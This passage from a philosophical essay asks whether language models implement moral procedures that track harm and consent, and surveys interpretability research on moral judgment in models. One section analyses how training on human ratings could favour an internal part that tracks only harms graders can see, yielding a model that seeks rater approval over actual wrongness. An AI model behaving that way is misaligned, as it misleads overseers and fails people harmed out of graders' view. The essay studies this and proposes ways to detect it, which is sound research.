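Harbecke and Shagrir don't think we need to trace every causal link to the surroundings. If the man sat in a tower and controlled a robot's arms with buttons, he would still perform the same computation. Likewise, we need to know which totals stop an operation, but not whether the hospital displays the total on a screen or prints it.

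### Selection by training

*Selected-effects* theories instead base a thing's function on its history. On these theories, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why there are hearts today. Some philosophers say that only natural selection can give a biological part a function. Others allow further kinds of selection, and Coelho Mollo mentions simple trial and error for tools.

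Training strengthens some connections because they improve the network's results, so what a part does can help explain why the network has it. This holds even though training isn't much like natural selection, since it usually adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many. Not every part is there because of what it does, and some may be left over from the random starting weights.

A part's function may also change. A language model could first develop a part that tracks harm because this helps it predict stories. Later training on human ratings might connect that part to the model's moral verdicts. Similarly, feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

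But if training gives parts their functions, we may not like the functions they get. Someone could argue as follows:

1. The function of a part is the effect that led selection to keep it.
2. Training keeps a part because it increases reward.
3. When training uses human ratings, the reward is the graders' approval.
4. So every part that this training keeps has the function of winning approval.
5. A part with that function doesn't have the function of respecting anyone.
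6. So a network that learns this way has no mechanism for respecting anyone, even if all its verdicts are correct.

A defender of Piccinini would reject the first premise. But even if we accept it, the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Natural selection kept hearts because they helped animals reproduce, but pumping blood is still a function of the heart, because that is how it helped. Similarly, if a part of the network increased reward by tracking harm, tracking harm can be its function.

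This reply works only if tracking harm is what earned the reward. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 conversations about acts that harm someone without consent. In 950, the graders can see the harm. In the other 50, the evidence is in a document that only the model receives. One possible part of the network responds to all these harms, and another responds only to those the graders can see. Both earn the same reward in the 950 conversations. In the other 50, the first part makes the model object to an act that looks harmless to the graders, so they mark the model down. Training then favours the second part, and the objection is largely right about the resulting network.

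If we remove those 50 conversations, the two parts earn the same reward throughout, so the ratings give us no reason to say that whichever part develops has the function of tracking harm rather than visible harm. If we instead keep the conversations and show the graders every document, the first part earns more. The reply then works, because training has rewarded the model for noticing harms that an approval-seeking shortcut would miss.

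Even in the original training, the first part might survive, perhaps because the network can learn it more easily than it can learn what graders see. Its function could still be to track harm, since doing so led to reward in 950 of 1,000 conversations and a part can have a function without being rewarded every time it performs it.

The fifth premise is also weaker than it looks. A shopkeeper may buy an accurate scale only because accurate weighing attracts customers, but the scale's function is still to weigh accurately. Similarly, a network could contain a part whose function is to track harm even if the company trained it only to please customers. The network would implement a value-respecting procedure if its verdicts depended on that part in the right way. This wouldn't show that the network deserves moral credit, just as buying an accurate scale doesn't show that the shopkeeper is virtuous.

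### What researchers can supply

To show that a language model has a mechanism for the person-by-person procedure, researchers would first have to locate the parts that compute W1 and W2. Methods such as distributed alignment search and automated circuit search can find candidates. Choosing between candidates is harder, because even a tiny network can contain many circuits that work, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed.

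Researchers who have the model's weights can easily remove and restore its parts. They should do both, using activations that the model produces in ordinary cases, and test combinations of parts to expose backups. Otherwise, a backup might compensate for a removed part and lead them to wrongly exclude that part from the mechanism.

They would also need evidence of how the parts work together. One experiment is to change only what the W1 part receives from the part that registers consent. W1 should change, and the verdict should change with it if nobody else is harmed without consent. Such experiments are possible, but explanations of large models usually cover only part of what happens inside them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

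The training history is the hardest to supply. Interpretability research has mostly described what networks have learned, and much less of it examines why particular mechanisms form. Researchers could start with the methods Barez and colleagues survey for following mechanisms as they develop and for estimating how individual training examples affected a model. These methods need copies of the model saved during training, or access to the training data, which outside researchers often don't have for commercial models.

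A more direct method is to repeat the final stage of training with different rewards. Researchers could train two identical copies of a model, letting the graders of one read every document and giving the graders of the other only summaries. They would then test how strongly the part that registers hidden threats affects each copy's verdicts. If repeated runs produced a much stronger connection between that part and the verdicts in the first copy, this would be good evidence that the connection exists because tracking threats earned reward. The experiment would be expensive for the largest models, but companies could start with smaller ones.

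## What the inner states represent, and what counts as an error

On the semantic account, which computation a network performs depends partly on what its states represent. A common argument for this view is that one device can fit two different procedures, even when we know all its parts and how they affect one another.

Suppose an electrical device carries out the step W = H and not C. It has two input wires and one output wire, each with a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when the first input is high and the second is low. If a high voltage means 1, the device computes whether an act harms someone who hasn't consented. If a low voltage means 1, it computes whether the act harms the person *or* the person hasn't consented:

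| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | no harm, no consent: 0 | harm, consent: 1 |
| low | high | low | no harm, consent: 0 | harm, no consent: 1 |
| high | low | high | harm, no consent: 1 | no harm, consent: 0 |
| high | high | low | harm, consent: 0 | no harm, no consent: 1 |

The second rule would be a terrible one to follow, because it treats people as wronged by anything they haven't agreed to, even if it does them no harm. But nothing inside the device favours the first reading. Sprevak made the same point in 2010 with a device that computes "and" under one labelling and "or" under the other.

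Language models seem to avoid this problem because their inputs and outputs are in English. We can't decide that "refuses" means "agrees" in the story, or that "permitted" means "forbidden" in the answer. Geiger and colleagues likewise assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and suggest that the states in between get theirs from their place in the procedure. If H stands for harm and C for consent, a state that depends on them in the right way stands for harm without consent. This solves the problem of swapped labels, but it leaves open whether H and C do stand for harm and consent.

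### Wrongness and disapproval

A company could install the two-unit network twice, with a separate program supplying each copy's inputs. For the first copy, the program reads the whole case file and reports whether the act harms each person and whether each person has freely agreed. For the second, the program predicts what human raters will believe about harm and agreement, given the material they will see. In the first copy, the W1 unit is active when the act wrongs person 1, meaning it harms them without their consent. In the second, it is active when the raters will disapprove of how the act treats person 1.

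The two copies agree as long as the raters are well informed and fair. They disagree about the landlord who got his tenant's agreement by threatening her. The first program finds the threat on page 40 and sets C1 to 0, so the unit is active. The raters' summary includes only the tenant's agreement, so the second program sets C1 to 1, and the unit stays at 0. The copies would also disagree if the raters saw everything but didn't care what happened to foreign tenants.

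The two copies have the same wiring, so any difference in what the unit represents must come from its connections to things outside the network. Rescorla gives a mathematical example in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*. Two physically identical machines operate on numerals, one in a society that uses base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Each has "115" and "20" in memory and produces "15". In the first society, this is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In the second, the numerals in memory stand for 187 and 26, which leave a remainder of 5, but "15" stands for 18, so only the first machine computes remainders.

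A trained language model has no separate program labeled with what it reports, so we would have to infer from the evidence which of the two copies the model resembles.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property.

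Suppose we apply these tests to the second copy, using 1,000 cases that each affect one person. The act wrongs that person in 500 of them. In 20 of those, someone has misled the raters, so they don't disapprove. The unit is therefore active in 480 cases.

The test for *information* is whether a probe can predict the property in cases it hasn't seen. A probe that predicts "wronged" whenever the unit is active is right in 980 of the 1,000 cases. Looking at the unit reduces our uncertainty about whether the act wrongs the person from 1 bit to about 0.12 bits on average, so the unit carries about 0.88 bits of information about being wronged. It carries slightly more about disapproval, which it predicts perfectly, but it easily passes the test for both.

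To test *use*, researchers erase the information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the outputs get worse. Because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, Harding proposes erasing it so that no plausible probe can recover it, which might mean no small linear probe. In our example, we can hold the unit at 0. The network then permits every act, so the number of verdicts that are correct about wrongness falls from 980 to 500, and the number that match the raters' opinions falls from 1,000 to 520. The unit therefore passes this test for both properties too.

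*Misrepresentation* matters because we want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. In our 20 cases with misled raters, the unit is at 0, so it misrepresents all 20 cases if it represents being wronged and none if it represents disapproval.

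Harding's framework lets the researcher settle whether the 20 cases are errors by stipulating the task and what counts as a better or worse output. They are errors if the task is to identify wrongs, but not if it is to predict ratings. Stipulating the task is reasonable when studying grammar, where everyone knows what the task is. But people disagree about which of the two tasks a model trained on ratings has learned.

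*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) offers different conditions, which don't depend on success. Someone who always held a map of Toronto the wrong way round would reliably get lost, but would still have a map of Toronto. Yetman requires that the state enable *robust* behaviour, meaning behaviour that would continue if the circumstances changed slightly, whether or not they ever do. In our example, if someone hides a letter from the raters, the second copy's verdicts stop following wrongs but continue to follow disapproval, so its unit is a much better candidate for representing disapproval than wrongs.

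### Role and history

Philosophers have also looked for a general theory of what gives a state its content. The main obstacle is what Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when poor light makes a horse look like one. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused an error, but "dog, or horse in poor light" describes the state's causes more accurately than "dog" does. Similarly, "wronged, unless someone has misled the raters" describes the causes of the second copy's unit better than "wronged" does.

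On *causal-role* theories, a state's content depends on what typically causes it and what it causes. The W1 units in the two copies have the same content if we count only causes and effects inside the network, but if we also count causes in the outside world, one unit represents wrongs and the other represents disapproval. Including outside causes is more useful here because it makes the content depend on what the network responds to.

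On *historical* theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what its past gave it the function of indicating, and it is in error when it fails to indicate that. The best-known difficulty is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on a strict historical theory his thoughts aren't about anything.

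Nicholas Shea thinks learning, like natural selection, can stabilise a system's behaviour and so help explain why it has representations. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once he starts learning from feedback. This makes it easier to apply a historical theory to language models, which learn but didn't evolve.

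The two kinds of theory can reach different conclusions about a state that developed during training on human ratings:

| Situation | Causal role, including causes in the world | History |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone sometimes misled the raters, and the state follows the raters | disapproval | disapproval |
| The raters were always well informed and fair | depends on what the state would do if someone misled them | undecided between wrongness and disapproval |
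| A network has the same weights by chance | the same as in the trained network | nothing yet |

The middle row is the hard case, in which the raters are perfect. Tracking wrongs and tracking disapproval earned the same reward, so the training history doesn't determine which one the state represents. A causal-role theorist can also use cases that never came up in training. On this view, if the state would stay at 0 when someone hid a threat from the raters, it represents disapproval.

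Harding points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so a historical theorist also has to decide which stages determine what a state represents. Suppose a state that tracks harm first developed to predict stories. If that stage determines its content, the state could represent harm even though later training rewarded only approval.

Another possibility is that a model's words get their meaning from the people who supplied its training data. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks how a credit-scoring system could refer to the property of being high risk, and draws on Saul Kripke's view that we can refer to something we know little about by using a word we got from other people. Raters who call an act "wrong" mean that it is wrong, not that they disapprove of it, and they can be mistaken. A model that learned the word from them might therefore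 also refer to wrongness, even when it copies their mistakes. This plausibly explains what the model's answer means, but the state that produced the answer could still be a prediction of disapproval.

### Whether content belongs to the computation

Mechanists can agree that a system's states have content and still deny that this content helps determine which computation the system performs. They can say that the electrical device's whole computation is its pattern of high and low voltages, and that "harmed and not consenting" is a description we add.

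Shagrir argues against this with a device that resembles the network in the two hospitals. Its output voltage is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes OR if a medium voltage means the same as a high one, and AND if it means the same as a low one. Shagrir concludes that something has to determine which procedure is relevant, and that the content of the device's states does so at least partly.

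Coelho Mollo replies that we don't need to select either procedure, because the computation is the full three-level pattern. Shagrir thinks this makes computations too hard to share. If two sensors do the same job in the same way, but one distinguishes an extra voltage level, they would perform different computations. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence. Piccinini would instead select the procedure by the device's effects on its surroundings, such as whether an arm moves. But Shagrir points out that an arm can also move a medium amount, so the question of which procedure to select comes up again.

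Even if Shagrir is right, his account doesn't distinguish wrongness from disapproval. He thinks a change of content changes the computation only if it changes which physical states are grouped together. If a sensor's states for green and red came to stand for apples and oranges, the sensor would still perform the same computation. By that test, both copies of the two-unit network also perform the same computation.

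Rescorla's position fits our problem better. He holds that some computation involves no representation. An ordinary lift, for example, can follow its control program without its states being about anything. On his view, a machine's states need to represent something only if the procedure's instructions mention it. A machine can follow an instruction to find the remainder when one number is divided by another only if its states represent numbers. The person-by-person procedure mentions harm and consent, so on this view, a network whose states represent raters' beliefs rather than harm and consent doesn't implement it, even if its wiring matches the procedure perfectly.

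Mechanists could accept this as a claim about moral procedures while keeping their own definition of computation. Williams argues that semantic and non-semantic theories are compatible, because non-semantic theories explain when a system has a given computational structure and semantic theories explain what the system computes. To show that a procedure respects values, we need to explain both.

### Adding and "quadding"

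If we know what a state is supposed to represent, we can say when it is mistaken. But we often have to work this out from the system's behaviour, which includes its mistakes. Kripke presented a famous version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says that she has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, where

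x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case, she should have answered 5. Her earlier answers fit both functions, so we need some other fact about her that makes 125 correct.

The *dispositional* reply is that she meant addition because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that some numbers are too long for anyone to read, so nobody has a disposition to add them. He also objected that people have dispositions to make mistakes. If the woman regularly forgets to carry, some function other than addition fits her dispositions exactly, and the dispositional reply implies that she is computing that function without error.

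Kripke used the same idea against functionalism about machines. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its role in the program that a system runs. But gears slip and wires melt, so a real machine would not always do what its program requires. We can call this a malfunction only if we know which program the machine is supposed to follow, and Kripke thought the designer's intentions determined that. Nobody designed a program for the brain or wrote the person-by-person procedure into a language model.

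In one way, the problem is worse for a neural network than for a person. The woman might remember to carry after a night's sleep, which is a reason to call her earlier answer a slip. But a network with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its weights produce its wrong verdicts in the same way as its right ones.

A better version of the dispositional reply would also consider the steps. If the woman adds each column correctly but leaves out one carry, we have some reason to say she was adding. Kripke would reply that the same doubt applies to each step, since her rule for carrying might also have an odd exception. Looking inside a network gives us many more facts to explain, but it doesn't completely remove this doubt.

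Geiger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using causal abstraction. Suppose a network almost perfectly matches a procedure that checks whether two faces have the same expression, but one pair with different expressions puts it into its usual state for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. A second procedure, identical except that it treats this pair as the same, matches the network exactly. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second procedure and has made no mistake. The natural claim that it misrepresented the faces holds only if we prefer the simpler, less exact description.

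They suggest some reasons to prefer it. A simpler procedure may predict new cases better, and a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Kripke thought that appealing to simplicity missed the point, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant but doesn't explain what would make either of them true. His objection is fair if we want a fact about error that doesn't depend on our interests, but it matters less if we want to predict what a model will do and correct its errors.

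Suppose a model gives 300 wrong verdicts in 100,000 cases. If the 300 cases have nothing in common, an exact description of the model has to list them all, and the list doesn't help us predict the next case. It is then better to keep the simple procedure as our description and call the 300 verdicts errors. If the cases all concern one group of people, adding a single clause makes the description exact and also lets us predict the verdict on the next member of the group.

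### One group of patients

Suppose a hospital's model follows the person-by-person procedure except when person 1 needs an interpreter, in which case it always behaves as though W1 were 0. Person 1 needs an interpreter in 1,600 of the 100,000 cases, and the sixteen combinations of harm and consent are equally common among them. The verdict is wrong only when the operation harms person 1 without consent and doesn't wrong person 2, which happens in 3 of the 16 combinations. The model therefore gives 300 wrong verdicts and is right 99.7% of the time. An interchange accuracy just below 100% could hide the same pattern.

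There are at least two ways in which this could happen. The hospital's notes about these patients may say only that the patient nodded, although nobody had explained the operation. One model takes a nod for consent and sets C1 to 1. Another correctly represents the patient as harmed and not consenting, but has an extra connection that sets W1 to 0 whenever there is an interpreter. On the hospital's own records, the two models give identical verdicts. We can separate them with new cases and interventions:

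| Test | Model that misreads nods | Model with an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient has an interpreter, and the notes say plainly that she refused | forbid | permit |
| The patient has no interpreter, and nodded without an explanation | permit | forbid |
| Original case, with the state for consent copied from a patient who refused | forbid | permit |
| Original case, with the state for "interpreter" copied from a patient who has none | permit | forbid |

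The first model seems to be making a mistake in carrying out the person-by-person procedure, but a sceptic could say that it correctly follows a procedure in which nodding counts as consent. Adding a sentence to the notes saying that nobody had explained the operation would help to tell which is true. If the state for consent then changes to 0, the nod was only misleading evidence, and the model corrects itself when given better evidence. If the state stays at 1 whatever else the notes contain, it probably represents something like recorded agreement, and the sceptic is right.

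The second model has all the information it needs and disregards it for one group, so the best description of its procedure includes the exception rather than treating it as a mistake of this kind. The discrimination is part of how the model works, though the company may never have intended it. Raters may have marked down objections on behalf of these patients, or the exception may be left over from something else the model learned. Either way, the procedure fails the insensitivity condition, because needing an interpreter doesn't make a patient's refusal matter less.

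Following a bad procedure correctly is no excuse, and the patients are no better off under one model than the other. The distinction matters mainly for what the hospital should do, since better notes would fix only the first model's verdicts.

### Separating wrongs from their usual signs

To find out whether a state represents being wronged, researchers need cases in which wrongs and their usual signs come apart. For disapproval, they could give the model the landlord's full file and mark which pages the reviewers will read:

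| Did the landlord threaten the tenant? | What the reviewers will read | A state for being wronged | A state for disapproval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | the threatening letter | 1 | 1 |
| yes | a summary that leaves out the threat | 1 | 0 |
| no | a forged threat, which the rest of the file exposes | 0 | 1 |
| no | an accurate summary | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary test cases resemble the first and last rows, where the two states have the same values, so researchers need cases like the middle rows to tell the states apart. They can use the same design for cue words, with one story that describes a wrong in mild language and another that describes a harmless act in violent language. If they know which training cases the raters judged wrongly, they can also check whether the state repeats those mistakes.

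A model might contain both states, so researchers also have to find out which one its verdict depends on. Finding that the verdict gets worse without a state isn't enough, as the 1,000 cases showed. A better test is whether changing the state causes the specific mistake we would expect from what it supposedly represents. Suppose researchers take the file in the second row and replace the state for the tenant's consent with its value from a file in which she agreed freely. The model's verdict should now be that the landlord may keep the deposit. When asked why, it should cite the tenant's agreement, and its answers should still reflect that she has lost money. If its answers instead deny that there was a deposit, or its verdicts start permitting threats in general, either the state represents something else or the intervention has changed more than consent.

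Researchers should also try correcting a wrong state, which is part of Harding's test for misrepresentation. If the model wrongly sides with a landlord and its state for the tenant's consent is 1 although the tenant didn't consent, setting that state to 0 should change the verdict. If it doesn't, the mistake came from somewhere else. Researchers should decide which verdicts count as mistakes before seeing any results, because otherwise they can always make a failed prediction fit by adding an exception to the procedure.

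## What has been found inside models that judge moral cases

Most researchers who look inside language models for moral judgment compare activations on moral sentences with activations on neutral ones, and call whatever differs "moral". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) points out that the two kinds of sentence differ in several ways at once. Suppose a model has to continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and one attention head influences whether the next word is "justified" or "wrong". The head might respond to what is morally at stake in the theft, to any sentence that invites a judgment of someone's conduct (including a judgment about manners or common sense), or just to the word "morally".

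Liga and colleagues designed controls to separate these possibilities. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which a small change of wording makes the phrase better or worse by some standard. Five annotators, who didn't know which standard each pair was supposed to illustrate, rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that the annotators understood as intended:

| Standard | Pairs | Example, with the worse version in brackets |
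| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 80 | Comforting (mocking) a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting (forgetting) the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting (avoiding) the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming (hacking) the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying (trusting) a surprising statistic before citing it |
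| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain (severe drought) |

The annotators rated how far each difference was a moral matter on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs in the next four rows averaged 0.2. The researchers then ran every pair through 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone.

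### Heads that serve every kind of judgment

Liga and colleagues used an earlier set of 73 pairs of phrases, one morally better than the other, to find the heads that matter. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and measured how far the model's next-word prediction moved towards approval. They selected ten heads in each model this way.

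In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the original neutral ones, but only because nearly all effects were larger on the moral pairs. This doesn't show that any head specialises in morality. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads, which gives the head's *share*. If the ten heads specialised in morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence.

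Averaged over the 14 models, the share was no larger on moral pairs than on the other four kinds. The ratio of the two was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models, the researchers had decided to treat any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 as too small a difference to matter. To check whether they had picked the wrong heads, they chose new ones using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The new heads did no better, with ratios of 1.04 and 0.99.

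The heads still contribute when the word "morally" is absent, so they do not just detect that word. Replacing their output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better moral phrase with the word and 18% without it. Even without the word, the heads' share of the preference was four to five times that of ten random heads. For the other four standards, the corresponding medians were 28% and 21%.

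The same heads matter for text that the researchers didn't write. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two groups by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. The result was weaker when the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence with a word like "good" or "wrong". With that format, removing the heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only about half of the models.

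On the mechanistic account, this is good evidence that the heads are parts of a mechanism. Removing them weakens the verdict, and replacing their output with their output from another case shifts it. On a control task that only required identifying which option contained a given word, removing them did little more damage than removing random heads. But the mechanism is for good-or-bad answers of every kind, and Liga and colleagues write that they "cannot currently tell what the head exactly computes".

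The heads' function is also uncertain. In the study, the pattern of shares was similar before and after developers turned the models into assistants, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. So on a selected-effects theory, any function these heads have probably comes mainly from learning to predict text, and less from later training on human preferences.

### Features that follow the word

Researchers also use *sparse autoencoders* to look for moral concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called *features*, from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Liga and colleagues used 14 sets of features, covering seven of the models, and selected the features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

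These features turned out to depend mostly on the last word of the prompt rather than its moral content. In one model, 91 features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral prompts, but the moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones didn't. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised their average activation to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007.

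The new pairs gave the same result. When "morally" came at the end, the features activated on phrases about things like harvests at 70 to 99% of their level on moral phrases. Without the word, the features barely activated even on moral phrases.

A set of features like this passes the simplest version of the mapping account's test, because we can pair "active" with "moral" and "inactive" with "neutral" and be right about nearly every original prompt. The pairing fails on new prompts that separate the word from the subject. The models may still represent moral content, because the sparse autoencoders captured very little of what changed in the activations between the better and worse phrases and might have missed it.

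### What is specific to morality

The models can classify a matter as moral. When prompted to complete "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability for 81 to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers also found a direction in the activations that carried this information even when the models weren't prompted for it.

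Removing or exchanging that direction reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, and affected the other kinds of pair less or not at all. So the models' classification of a case as moral contributes to their verdicts, but only a little. Removing a few hundred neurons that distinguished moral norms from other norms had a similar effect, 5 to 9%, in four Llama models.

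Even this small effect may have more to do with the situation than with morality. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins", pairs of cases that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt (a moral matter) or your own (mainly a prudential one). Removing the neurons weakened both judgments about equally, except in two models, where the moral one fell by one or two percentage points more. The models' answers did distinguish the twins in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, where the difference between the better and worse versions was larger when someone else was at risk. It was never smaller in the other combinations.

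### What follows from shared machinery

These heads should not be called a moral circuit, and anyone who changed them to improve a model's moral judgments would probably also change its judgments about tents and hedges.

The models may still follow a moral procedure, because different procedures can share a step, as a calculator's routines for tax and for cooking times both use multiplication. Suppose we add two units, R and B, to the two-unit network. R is 1 when an act is foolish, meaning that it harms the agent's own interests for no good reason. B receives W1, W2 and R and produces the word "bad" if any of them is 1. If we copy B's output from a good case into a bad one, the moral and prudential answers change equally, so B's ratio is 1.00. But the network still works out who suffers harm without consent before it reaches B.

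But the ratio would also be 1.00 if B received its input from a single unit that recognised unpleasant words, such as "mocking" and "forgetting". Such a network would not assess whether anyone is harmed or consents. To distinguish it from one that does, we have to examine what comes before the shared step.

One of Liga and colleagues' results makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. They tested the heads on 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. The heads may therefore respond to whether things go well or badly for someone, which is much simpler than whether anyone acted wrongly. But most of the preference survives when the heads are removed, and a moral assessment could be in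 the parts that remain.

If all the models' verdicts did pass through a single scale from good to bad, the models could be following a weighing procedure, which needs only such a scale. A constraint-checking procedure treats a false promise differently from a large harm, so a model following one would have to record that difference somewhere before the scale. On Sliwa's view, moral worth requires knowing that an act is right, so a state that means "bad in some way" would not be enough. The models would also have to use their information that the matter is a moral one.

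### Directions for moral concerns

The largest models in this research have about 70 billion parameters. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a direction in the activations by taking the average on about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average on about 200 breaches of ordinary social convention.

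They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, each direction distinguished posts about its concern from posts about social norms slightly better than chance. In the model with the clearest separation, a random post about a given concern scored higher than a random post about social norms roughly 66% of the time (chance would be 50%). Social norms are a useful control because a direction that only tracked disapproval would be less likely to separate the two kinds of post.

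The researchers also added each direction to the activations while the models answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of the direction steadily shifted the answers as expected. In the four models where the researchers could use sparse autoencoder features instead, these features shifted the answers more than the original directions did in 17 of 20 combinations.

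This is stronger evidence than probes alone provide, since the directions affect the models' outputs. It falls short of the causal account's standard because care and fairness aren't steps in a stated procedure, so there is no prediction about how one should affect the other or how they should combine. The questionnaire measures general attitudes, such as valuing compassion, and a model could express these without using them to judge a case. Adding the directions also shifted the models' answers about their political views, which suggests that each direction encodes more than its label describes. Showing that the directions separate posts and shift answers also isn't enough on its own to rule out a parasite feature.

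In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the directions the probes found had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent moral concerns as distinct but related. Because this study used only probes, it meets the mapping account's standard at most. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) went beyond probes by using swaps in one model, and found that its moral judgments drew on a broad range of moral information while its refusals depended mostly on harm.

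In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for something closer to a way of reasoning. For each scenario, Shi asked models whether the act was acceptable given a social rule, and separately whether it was acceptable given its effects on people. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one direction distinguished the two kinds of question and another distinguished acceptable from unacceptable acts, with almost no overlap between the two directions. Adding the first direction changed the models' verdicts more than twice as much as adding random directions did.

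A probe for the first direction was perfect on test questions that used the same templates as its training questions. On 32 questions with new wording, it was right 59% of the time and a simple keyword list was right 75% of the time, a difference of only five answers. Still, the probe's poor result means it may have learned mainly how people phrase questions about rules. Shi concludes only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question, and leaves open whether they reason in that style.

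### Framing and fine-tuning

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, asked whether the setting of a dilemma affects which parts of a model become active. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a platform that lists the most active neurons with AI-written descriptions of what each responds to. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, where a person can save five people by sacrificing another, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third on the list, compared with ninth in other dilemmas and role-play. Some of the most prominent descriptions were about the setting, such as levers and switches.

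This suggested that a prompt's vocabulary might select a family of neurons, which then shapes the verdict. The paper first appeared in June, and its October 2026 version presents this idea only as a hypothesis. The researchers changed nothing inside the model, kept one response per prompt and didn't check the descriptions on these prompts. They found no difference in how highly the ethics-related neurons ranked between 15 trolley prompts that varied the switching mechanism and 16 others that varied the people's identities.

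The study doesn't meet the standard of any of the four accounts, and Dasdan and colleagues don't claim that it does. They note that a small share of ethics-labelled neurons doesn't show that ethics plays a small part, because neurons without such labels could carry out moral reasoning together. The W1 unit might easily be labelled "medical permission". Dasdan and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, *mechanistic alignment*, which requires that ethically relevant features cause the verdict and still do so when the framing changes. This is close to requiring the model's internal states, as well as its answers, to meet the sensitivity and insensitivity conditions.

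Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did intervene. They studied the *Knobe effect*, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful, even if the agent was equally indifferent to both. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones:

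| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After replacing one layer's activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study with the same kind of scenario, the difference for people was 3.15. For the last column, the researchers ran the original model, before fine-tuning, on the same scenario, copied its activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish. The column gives the result for the layer that worked best. Replacing a layer of this kind lowered scores on general benchmarks by only about one percentage point.

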